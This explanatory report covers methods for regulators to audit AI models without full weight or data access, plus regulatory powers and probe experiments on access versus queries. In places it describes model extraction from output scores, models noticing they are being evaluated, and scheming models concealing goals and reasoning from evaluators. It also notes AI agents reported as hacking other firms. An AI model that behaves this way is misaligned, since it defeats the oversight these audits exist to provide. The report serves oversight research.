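# How regulators can audit a developer's trained models without full access to weights or data

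## What a regulator wants to check and what the developer withholds

In an audit of an AI model, someone outside the company that built it (the developer) checks whether the model meets a stated rule. The rule might say that a chatbot must refuse to help with weapons, or that a lending model must approve men and women at similar rates. Such audits are difficult because the developer holds nearly everything an inspector would want to examine, including the trained model, the data used to train it and usually the computers it runs on, and seldom hands these over. Cryptographers, hardware engineers and policy researchers have proposed several ways to audit models without full access, and a few of these have had real trials.

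Suppose a regulator has to decide whether a new chatbot may go on sale. The rule requires the model to refuse at least 98% of requests for help with a chemical or biological weapon. The regulator has 1,000 unpublished requests of this kind that specialists wrote for it. The developer reasonably won't let outsiders copy the finished model or inspect its training data. The regulator, also reasonably, won't share its requests, because a developer that had them could train its next model to refuse exactly those 1,000 and little else.

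*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a real test closely resembling this case, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, answered prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) from the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Staff of AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute, judged the answers. Google withheld its model and AVERI withheld the prompts. This was a trial of a method, and no licence depended on it. AVERI is not a regulator, and most of the paper's authors work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes the software.

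### What there is to inspect

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, with some code to run it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines weights as the numerical parameters that fix a model's behaviour. Whoever holds the file can reuse or modify the model. During training, the developer feeds the model a vast number of examples, called training data, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. The weights then stay the same until someone trains the model further.

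When a user types a question, the software turns the words into numbers and passes them through the model layer by layer, combining them with the weights at each step. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every question, while the weights stay the same. The last layer gives a score to each possible next word. The software picks one and repeats this for each word of the output. An auditor who has only outputs can see that a model refused a question, but one who also has activations can look for the cause of the refusal. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists techniques that identify internal features tied to particular concepts and then test whether altering a feature changes the answer.

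A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment during or after training, and developers make many of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training begins with a stage of weeks or months that produces a "base model", after which developers alternate further training with tests until the model meets their specification. Each round can produce another checkpoint, so a rule about "the model" is ambiguous unless the regulator specifies which checkpoint it means.

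For most rules, the version to check will be the one the public uses. Earlier checkpoints can still be informative, because they let evaluators examine how capabilities and behaviours develop over training (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). For example, *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) compares three checkpoints of a Llama model, from Meta's family of openly released models, on the same test cases, in some of which the correct decision was "ask". The original model chose "ask" in 48.94% of those cases, the checkpoint just before the final stage of training in 4.26%, and the final checkpoint in none. Nearly all the damage came before the final stage, but anyone who had only the first and last checkpoints would probably have blamed that stage.

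Two checkpoints can also behave alike but differ internally. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compares a pair that both refuse almost every request in a benchmark of harmful requests but had different past exposure to harmful material. Their internals differed, and they responded differently when later given the same amount of harmful training. The refusal rate alone would not reveal this difference to a regulator concerned about what happens when customers retrain a model. Regulators may also want tests repeated during training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that could prove that certain tests ran at regular intervals, so that an outsider could follow a model's capabilities as they grow.

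### Why both sides keep secrets

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes why developers withhold access. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, by an estimate it cites, and anyone who steals the weights gets the result of that spending, along with any dangerous abilities the model has. Activations are sensitive to the extent that someone could use them to reconstruct the model. Training data is expensive to assemble and may contain users' private information, and a developer may not want copyright holders to see what is in it. Some developers also have a less respectable reason to be vague about versions, since the version that sells best may not be the one that does best in an audit.

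The regulator's main secret is its audit set, the inputs on which it bases its verdict. If these questions leak into a model's training data, deliberately or not, they measure only memory. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also be dangerous in themselves. The regulator has reason to keep its methods secret too. Bucknall and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and changed the emission controls accordingly. An AI developer wouldn't need such software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

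Bucknall and colleagues express the conflict in set notation. P<sub>M</sub> is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator requires from the owner. P<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R<sub>M</sub> is what the owner requires from the evaluator. A "mutual privacy problem" exists when P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty. The first overlap can include the model's activations, and the second can include the evaluator's test questions. The owner has no direct need to read those questions, but it wants assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits, and the natural way to get it is to watch what the evaluator types.

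### Four requirements

For the regulator's verdict to mean what it appears to mean, and for both sides to accept the procedure, four things have to hold:

1. The test runs on the right model.
2. The computer carries out the agreed computation.
3. Each side's secrets stay hidden.
4. The result holds in real use.

A regulator needs to check that the audited model is the one the rule covers. A developer could show the auditor a cautious version and sell customers a more permissive one, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists detecting such a switch as an unsolved problem. The two models can also differ without bad faith. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that a model may change considerably during a 20-day evaluation before release, so the public gets a different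 model from the one the evaluators saw. Intermediate checkpoints are even harder to verify, because they are normally never sold and an outsider has nothing to compare them with.

In the agreed computation, every question goes into the model unaltered, every answer comes back as the model gave it, and the scoring follows the rule both sides accepted. Trask and colleagues call this veracity and distinguish it from privacy. The two need different defences because a computer's operator can violate privacy by reading the data that passes through it, and veracity by running a different program and sending back false results.

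Secrecy has to cover the audit's results as well as its inputs. A bare pass or fail reveals very little about the weights, but more detailed results reveal more. Charnock and colleagues warn that the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its architecture, including the size of its internal layers. The parties therefore need to agree beforehand on who learns what, and in how much detail.

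Test results may not hold in real use. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities from Singapore's AI safety institute, says that laboratory findings translate poorly to real settings and that some recent models can tell when they are being evaluated. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked on being evaluated so often that Apollo did not regard its own tests as reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Developers also keep adjusting their models and the software around them, so Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

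The answers a developer reports can satisfy a rule that the model itself breaks. Suppose a lending model decides on 400 test applications, 200 from men and 200 from women, under a rule that approval rates may differ by at most 5 percentage points. The model approves 72 men (36%) and 60 women (30%), so it should fail. But the regulator sees only the answers that the developer sends back. If the developer reports two of the approved men as refused, the reported rate for men falls to 35% and the model passes.

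*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. If *d* is the true gap, ε the permitted gap and *n* the size of the smaller group, the developer must alter at least (*d* − ε) × *n* answers, rounded up, which here is 0.01 × 200 = 2. The developer's weights stayed secret, and the right model may well have processed every application, but the developer did not carry out the agreed computation, which included reporting the answers truthfully.

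*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) presents a case in which a financial institution proves mathematically that its declared model computed certain credit-risk scores correctly, without disclosing the model's parameters. The auditor must still find out where the approved test inputs came from, whether the proof establishes what the regulator's rule requires, and whether the institution uses that model on its customers.

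### Curious parties and malicious ones

How much protection an audit needs depends on what each side might do. Cryptographers call a party honest-but-curious if it follows the agreed steps but tries to learn secrets from what it sees, and malicious if it may depart from those steps. An honest-but-curious developer would run all 1,000 weapons questions and return the true answers, but keep a log of the questions to study later. A malicious developer might edit the answers or substitute a different model during the audit. Godinot and colleagues assume a malicious company that would rather change a few answers than pay to improve its system.

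A developer that is curious about a regulator's questions can use what it learns to manipulate the audit. Godinot and colleagues recount a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's Ad Library, a tool for searching advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for when they were investigating scam advertisements, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted what turned up in Japan. The regulators' searches then gave an impression of compliance, although Meta had not adopted systematic scam filtering. This case involved a collection of advertisements, not an AI model, but a developer that can read audit questions is in much the same position. Hiding the questions therefore also helps to prevent the developer from manipulating the answers.

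Regulators can also be curious or malicious. A curious regulator might study the outputs for clues to the model's design, while a malicious one might replace the agreed audit set with questions designed to extract the model.

### Commitments

Many of the methods use a cryptographic tool called a commitment, a short value that fixes a hidden file so that its owner cannot swap the file later without detection. To commit to a checkpoint, the developer joins the file to a long random number and puts both through a hash function, a public procedure that reduces a file of any size to a short string of characters. The developer gives the regulator the string. Nobody can work out the weights from the string or feasibly find a second file that produces the same string. Later, someone with the file and the random number can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the regulator's string.

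A regulator who may not see the weights can't check them against the developer's commitment directly. The check requires a third party both sides trust, a sealed machine, or a proof that the two match. The commitment also doesn't show that a given answer came from the committed file. But if the developer commits before the regulator picks its questions, the developer can't tailor the checkpoint to them afterwards. Reuel and colleagues discuss a proposal to save hashed snapshots of the weights throughout training, so that a verifier could later check the claimed history of a model. A developer can also commit to its answers, which stops it from changing them halfway through an audit, and a regulator can commit to its audit set to show that it didn't choose the questions after seeing how the model did.

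### The options

The simplest approach is to test the model with independent data, which doesn't require access to anything the developer withholds. The regulator sends the model questions that are public, or that it or a third party has collected, and compares the answers with what it knows from other sources.

Alternatively, the developer can run the computation itself and return only the result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how outside researchers studied the video site Dailymotion's recommendations this way. Dailymotion put its data on a secure server and gave the researchers mock data for developing their code. It then reviewed the code and allowed it to run on the real data, which the researchers never saw.

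Encrypted computation keeps inputs unreadable during processing. With homomorphic encryption, the developer's computer processes encrypted questions, and only the regulator can decrypt the answers. This takes extra computing time, which grows with the size of the model. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. In private information retrieval, a more limited variant, the developer answers a large pool of questions and the regulator retrieves some of the answers without revealing which ones.

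A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer run the model on its own machines and attach a mathematical proof that the answers came from the committed weights. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

With sealed hardware, both sides put their secrets into a secure enclave, an area of a chip whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The chip issues a signed report, called an attestation, of which code is running there. The Gemini trial used this method, as did an earlier rehearsal between the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, in which GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for a secret one. Beers and Toner report that the rehearsal's evaluation took under two hours once everything was in the enclave. Bucknall and colleagues also raise the possibility of using a neutral intermediary, which needs no new technology. The intermediary would see the whole evaluation and tell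 each side only what it is entitled to know.

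## How much access regulators get and how much they need

A regulator's choice among these methods depends on what it can legally demand and what it needs to see to reach a verdict. If it can order a developer to hand over the weights, it can run its own tests on its own machines, provided it can keep them secure. If it can only query the model, it may need one of the more elaborate methods, or queries may be enough.

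Researchers usually sort access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and sees only outputs, usually through an application programming interface (API), the channel that customers' software uses to reach the model. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers behind an output, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor see the activations and, at its fullest, the weights. Access to source code, training data and earlier checkpoints is separate, since a developer could show an auditor every activation of the finished model without revealing any of these.

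### What regulators may demand

The European Union has the broadest powers on paper. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises their developers. Under the Act's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), the Commission may request the documentation the Act requires developers to draw up and any further information it needs to assess compliance. A developer that sends incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

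If that information is insufficient, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, the Office may conduct its own evaluation of the model, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so. In the European Commission's current text, Article 92 allows requests for access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Each request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for refusal.

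The detailed rules for applying Article 92 mention weights, although the article itself doesn't. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lists the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access to "inspect and modify the system state" during an interaction, which would presumably cover activations. The Commission may ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, or more, as long as the request suits the aims of the evaluation. It may also order the developer to disable any logging that could record the evaluators' activity, which would help against the kind of monitoring that Reuters reported at Meta. However, the Commission can't easily confirm that the developer has disabled logging on its own machines.

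The list doesn't include intermediate checkpoints, and the wording can be read either way on whether the Commission's power extends to them. The Commission could argue that it does, because the list is open-ended and some employees must have access to checkpoints. A developer could reply that the power covers only "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and that a partly trained version that isn't sold is a different model.

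Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers began on 2 August 2026 and that the maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office began by requesting information, and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other firms. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Commission was still questioning both companies about safety incidents in late November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission can also negotiate access. On 1 June, two months before its powers began, it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access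 to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

California's officials get much less. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains the main duties of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced models. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they handle catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Roughly every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They may redact trade secrets if they keep the full text for five years. The section doesn't give the state access to source code, weights or checkpoints, and it mentions weights only to require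 that developers describe how they protect unreleased ones. State officials therefore read a developer's own account of its model, although the law forbids materially false statements in it.

The US federal government relies on a voluntary arrangement. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, helped by a classified test of hacking ability. The order promises to protect developers' intellectual property and says it does not impose compulsory licensing. It doesn't specify whether "access" means a chat window, the activations or the weights.

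The White House's framework for testing AI models might specify how much access regulators get, but few outsiders have seen it. The administration finalised it in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unreleased on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers. The NSA's deputy director has said that the agency wants access to "all" models but has not said which companies are taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

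"Voluntary" may also be the wrong word. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These cases show that the government has considerable power over whether a model goes on sale, but they show little about how closely it can inspect one. Of the three sets of published rules, only the EU's cover source code and weights, and none mentions intermediate checkpoints.

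### What outputs can reveal

Developers have reasons to limit access to outputs as well as weights. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites several attacks that need only an API.

One risk of giving outsiders more access is model extraction, in which they reconstruct part of a model from its responses. *Stealing part of a production language model*, a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and others, describes such an attack. The last step of a typical language model multiplies a list of *h* activations by a fixed matrix of weights, *W*, to get a score for each of the *V* words in its vocabulary. Suppose *h* is 4,000 and *V* is 100,000. Each prompt then produces 100,000 scores, but they can vary in only 4,000 independent ways because they all come from the same 4,000 activations. Someone who collects the full scores for 5,000 varied prompts and counts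 the independent directions among them (the rank of the resulting table) will find 4,000, which is the width of a hidden layer. The same table also determines *W*, up to an unknown change of coordinates. An API that returns only the chosen words doesn't reveal these scores directly, so this attack is a reason for developers to be more careful with grey-box access than with black-box access.

Other attacks need only the text a model outputs. A user can sometimes get a model to reproduce passages from its training data, and the researchers cite a 2026 study that extracted books from commercial models. In distillation, someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model to imitate them. Orca, for example, learned from explanations written by GPT-4. A competitor can acquire part of an expensive model's ability this way without seeing its weights.

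How much an audit adds to these risks depends on how much information leaves the developer and what kind it is. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes "diffuse" secrets, which are valuable only in bulk, from "concentrated" ones, which fit into a few sentences. Training data is diffuse, so a developer can protect it by keeping the analysis on its own machines and limiting how much data can leave them. A clever detail of the training algorithm is concentrated. Network controls can't protect it once an auditor has read it, so the usual protection is a non-disclosure agreement.

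By this standard, secrecy is a weak reason to refuse black-box testing of a model already on sale, since a thousand audit answers are of little use for distillation and any paying customer can collect more. It is a stronger reason to refuse access to code, training methods and unreleased checkpoints. But Apollo Research notes that other industries give outsiders similar access, as when financial auditors see confidential accounts and chip factories handle the designs of competing clients.

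### What deeper access buys

Supporters of deeper access argue that auditors cannot find some faults from outputs alone. Goyal and colleagues cite an "auditing game" in which a team with the weights and training data discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. But they also cite a study in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that used its outputs. They ran their own experiments to measure how much access helps, while also varying the number of queries an auditor may make and the computing power available for analysing the responses.

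The researchers used a "probe", a small neural network, in place of an auditor and trained it to draw the audit's conclusion from whatever information it got from the audited model. For every combination of access level, number of queries and probe size, they trained the probe 64 times from different random starting points and scored it on cases it hadn't seen. They then drew curves through the combinations that scored equally well. Where a curve runs from high access and few queries to low access and many queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other. They applied the method to three tasks.

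| | Fairness gaps | Altered answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models |
| What the probe decides | How far apart two groups' outcomes are | Whether the reported answer belongs to a different input | Whether a reply is a lie |
| Least access | Yes/no prediction | Yes/no prediction | Text of the reply |
| Most access | All three hidden layers | All three hidden layers | Activations at six depths |
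| Queries allowed | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Weights in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

In the fairness task, each classifier took five numbers, one of which marked which of two groups a case belonged to, and returned yes or no. The probe had to estimate the demographic parity gap, which is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions (|P(yes | group 1) − P(yes | group 0)|). The researchers trained the classifiers on artificial data, rewarding some for a large gap and penalising others for one, so that the gaps varied widely. They then trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested it on 253 others.

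More access to the model made little difference. Moving from bare predictions to all the hidden layers (the layers between input and output) reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, or one to three percentage points. Making more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 weights, and using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor can estimate the gap from them and mainly needs enough of them.

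The lending example shows how many applicants an audit can need. If its 200 men and 200 women are a random sample of applicants, with approval rates of 36% and 30%, the standard error of the gap is √(0.36 × 0.64/200 + 0.30 × 0.70/200), or about 4.7 percentage points. That is nearly as large as the five-point limit. To reduce the standard error to one point, the regulator would need about 4,400 applicants of each sex, but it would not need access to the model's hidden layers.

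The benefit of a bigger probe is harder to apply to real audits. A regulator with plenty of answers can calculate a gap by subtraction on any laptop. The probe had to process many inputs (5,450 at 100 queries), and the smallest probes had only one unit in each layer. This design probably accounts for some of the apparent value of computing power.

### Detecting altered answers

The fairness result assumes that the developer reports the model's answers truthfully. Goyal and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer that answers a query with the model's response to another input. They chose the closest input that got the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The lender who reports two approved men as refused does something similar.

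They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50, and perfect detection gives 1. For example, if three altered answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the altered answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

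Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on where the auditor sets the threshold for an alarm. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when what it is looking for is rare. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies and the detector flags 5% of honest replies at the chosen threshold, the auditor gets 495 false alarms, regardless of how many lies the detector catches.

With yes/no predictions alone, the probes stayed at an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries, because a "no" looks the same whichever applicant receives it. Adding the model's raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer then added almost nothing, while the first hidden layer added 0.05, plausibly because it retains information about the input that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.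 Even with everything visible, the average AUROC was only around 0.7.

Black-box access is enough to measure a fairness gap only if the regulator has some other assurance that the answers are genuine.

The simulated developer was also fairly easy to catch because it passed on real activations from the wrong input. A malicious developer could instead fabricate activations to match the false answer. The researchers expect that to be harder than flipping a "yes" to a "no", but they didn't test it. Their scale of access also doesn't include the weights. An auditor who had the weights could rerun the query and compare the answers without a probe.

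Both tasks used tiny models, with five inputs and hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. More importantly, the researchers could train over a thousand similar models to teach each probe to recognize fairness or manipulation from a model's internals. No regulator could do this with commercial chatbots. The results from these small classifiers show that the value of access depends on the question the auditor is asking, but not how much access an auditor of a large model would need.

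### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four openly available language models: Mistral (24 billion weights), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). Each model received a user's question about whether a statement was true or false, along with a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the hidden instruction.

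Access mattered most here, mainly access to the hidden layer nearest the output. Activations from that layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data made up for some of the missing access. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without hidden layers, compared with 0.06 with them. But a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92. Combining 3,000 transcripts with one hidden layer raised the score to 0.98. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

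The models differed considerably in how much extra access helped, so asking for only one hidden layer, though a modest demand, might not suit all of them. Probes using only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. Mistral was also the only model on which deeper layers kept helping and on which more data could replace the missing layers. An access rule calibrated on one developer's model could be too generous or too strict for another's.

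The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. The researchers tested them on models that denied knowing the answer to a harmful question, chose a different answer when a user stated harmful intentions, or misdescribed themselves in a game of persuasion. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lies used in training to 0.67 on the new kinds. The probes did no better than guessing when a model deliberately chose a wrong answer, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral.

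More training data often made this worse. Beyond about 560 transcripts, the probes with access to hidden layers kept improving on familiar lies but declined on new ones. They were probably learning the peculiarities of one kind of lie, and may even have been detecting traces of the hidden instruction to deceive rather than the deception itself. Consistent with this, the drop on Llama was smallest for the game of persuasion, where the hidden instructions can also include an order to lie.

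This is a serious limitation for a regulator, who will mostly care about lies the model wasn't told to tell. A detector trained on instructed lies gives little assurance about those, even with full access to the activations. The models are also older and smaller than those a regulator would be inspecting in late 2026.

The scores may be too high or too low. The contour charts show the best of 64 runs, selected on the test data, which inflates the probes' scores, but a better-designed detector might do more with the same access. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, queries and computing power together for each type of audit. That seems right, although their figures depend too much on these particular models to be written into law.

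### Auditing the training run

Those experiments all examined finished models. Apollo Research, the company that distrusted its own tests of Claude 4.6, argues that even complete access to a finished model may not be enough to assess the risk of scheming. A scheming AI secretly pursues goals its developers never wanted and hides its intentions or abilities from them.

To escape detection in its final form, a scheming model would have to be good enough at concealment to misbehave only when it could get away with it. Its reasoning would also have to be too obscure for evaluators to work out how it would have acted in other circumstances. If both conditions held, the evidence might survive only in earlier checkpoints, from when the model still showed its aims openly. The company is very uncertain about this but thinks scheming is likely to be substantially easier to detect during training.

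It therefore proposes that outsiders carry out "training-run assessments", which it divides into three kinds:

- **Checkpoint evaluations** test intermediate checkpoints for tendencies such as seeking power or behaving well only to influence training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and return the transcripts, or give the evaluator an API to the checkpoints. An API is more useful because the evaluator can follow up on surprises.
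- **Data inspections** examine what went into training, including example answers, practice tasks and records of the model's attempts at them. These could show whether the developer's own training had been rewarding deception.
- **Process reviews** cover the developer's decisions, such as what it saw go wrong and how it responded.

Process reviews can show how many times a developer has adjusted training to change a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), which someone who sees only the final checkpoint can't tell. Suppose a developer notices alarming passages in the chain of thought and adds training examples with more pleasant reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many rounds the developer has in effect trained the model to keep its reasoning looking harmless, and the chain of thought is no longer good evidence of what the model is doing.

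The most obvious objection is that access would expose developers' secrets. Evaluators would need to read many raw chains of thought, which are valuable for distillation, and inspecting the data would reveal details of the training method. Apollo Research suggests starting with old training runs, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Developers may also hesitate to run an outsider's test code on their own systems, so Apollo proposes having AI coding agents scan it first.

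Developers might add that they know their own training runs far better than any outsider could. Apollo Research accepts this but replies that developers mostly look for problems that make the product worse, and a well-hidden scheming model might not cause any. Delay is less of a concern than with tests before release, because outsiders can work while training continues.

The lack of an established method is harder to overcome. Apollo Research says nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge outside experiments, so nobody knows how to test for one properly even with perfect access. Evaluators need to see training runs to develop a method, but developers have little reason to open their runs until a method is proven. It is also unclear how much corrective training is too much. Apollo has an interest in promoting these assessments, since it intends to carry them out itself. Its case for trying them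 on a small scale is good, but it has not yet shown that they would catch anything.

The company doesn't expect regulation to make such assessments compulsory in time, so it has designed them for developers who agree to take part. In the most cautious version of a data inspection, the evaluator never sees the training data. It writes instructions for an AI grader, for example to look for signs that the model is gaming its training, and the developer runs the grader and sends back the scores. Apollo Research thinks evaluators would almost certainly need to see some raw data to refine their instructions. They would also have to trust the developer to grade all the data and report the scores truthfully.

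## Testing with public, third-party or secret data

A regulator can test many kinds of model behaviour with only black-box access, without the developer's weights or data. The regulator first defines a failure, such as giving useful help with a weapon. It then collects inputs, sends them to the model and scores the outputs. The share of failures estimates how often the model would fail in general.

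### How much a clean result proves

Even if the chatbot refuses all 1,000 of the regulator's weapons requests, it might still answer the next one. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that would still have at least a 5% chance of producing no failures. This rate is about 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. So 1,000 tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%.

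The 0.3% bound is well within the 2% that the rule allows, and about 150 clean tests would have been enough to satisfy the rule. But if failures are dangerous, a rate of 0.3% isn't very reassuring, because someone who tried 100 independent wordings would have about a 26% chance of getting an answer. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the regulator would need three million clean tests.

If the model fails some of the tests, the regulator needs a pass mark stricter than the legal limit of 2%. A model with a true failure rate of 2.9% would still fail 20 or fewer of 1,000 tests (2%) about one time in 20. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%, the regulator can accept at most 12 failures.

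These figures also depend on the tests being independent. If specialists wrote 100 requests and reworded each one ten times, the model might treat all ten versions alike. The regulator would then have only as much evidence as 100 tests provide, and finding no failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%.

### When the tests don't resemble real use

The calculation applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Suppose the regulator writes all its requests in English, but 10% of real requests are in other languages and the model answers a quarter of those. The true failure rate is then at least 2.5%, which breaks the rule, even if the English test finds no failures. Adding more English requests would make the regulator more confident that the model complies, but would not reveal the failures in other languages.

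Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) prove in *P2NIA* how large this kind of error can be for fairness audits. They measure the difference between the real population and the auditor's sample by total variation distance, the largest difference between the two in the probability of any set of cases. If the distance is α, the auditor's estimate of the demographic parity gap can be wrong by as much as α.

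For example, suppose a lender treats men and women equally unless they are self-employed, in which case it approves every man and no woman. None of its real applicants is self-employed, so its true gap in approval rates is zero. If 10% of the regulator's test applicants are self-employed, the regulator will measure a gap of 10 percentage points. Conversely, if 10% of real applicants are self-employed and the test includes none, the regulator will miss a 10-point gap.

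This is a worst case, but the researchers also found large errors with real data. They trained a model on census data from California to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, then audited it with data from each of the other states. The model's true gap between men and women in California was 0.01. On average, the estimates from other states were off by about 0.13, and data from Utah, Idaho, Nebraska, Wyoming or the Dakotas would have led an auditor to the wrong verdict even under a lenient limit of 0.2. The Utah estimate, for example, may have accurately described how the model would treat people in Utah, but the audit needed to measure how it treated its users in California.

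### What outside data can't answer

Outside data works well for testing how a model responds to chosen inputs, such as whether it refuses a request or how it treats two applicants who differ only in sex. The regulator can also measure accuracy if it knows the right answers.

Regulators usually need the developer's data to answer questions about the model's actual users. They can't tell whether a lender approves its male and female applicants at similar rates without knowing who applies. Some fairness measures also require the true outcomes. Equality of opportunity, for instance, compares approval rates among the men and women who would repay, so the auditor must know who would repay as well as what the model decided. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the auditor knows the true outcomes. For loans, the lender is likely to hold the repayment records.

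A model's outputs can sometimes reveal what it was trained on. If a model writes out a long, unusual passage word for word, it has almost certainly seen that passage, but the passage may have been in its training data even if the model doesn't reproduce it. A regulator that needs to know whether the developer used certain medical records or copyrighted books will therefore have to examine the training data or have someone else do so.

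### Where the inputs come from

The regulator has several possible sources of test data:

| Source | Who can see it before the test | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Anyone | Cheap, and others can repeat the test | The model may have trained on it |
| Data held by a third party, such as a hospital | The holder | Real cases that the developer may never have seen | May not match the developer's users |
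| Secret test set | The regulator and its writers | The developer can't prepare for the exact questions | Loses value with use |
| Synthetic data from the developer | The developer | Can closely match real users | The regulator must trust the developer |

Public benchmarks have become much less reliable because of contamination, which occurs when test material gets into a model's training data.

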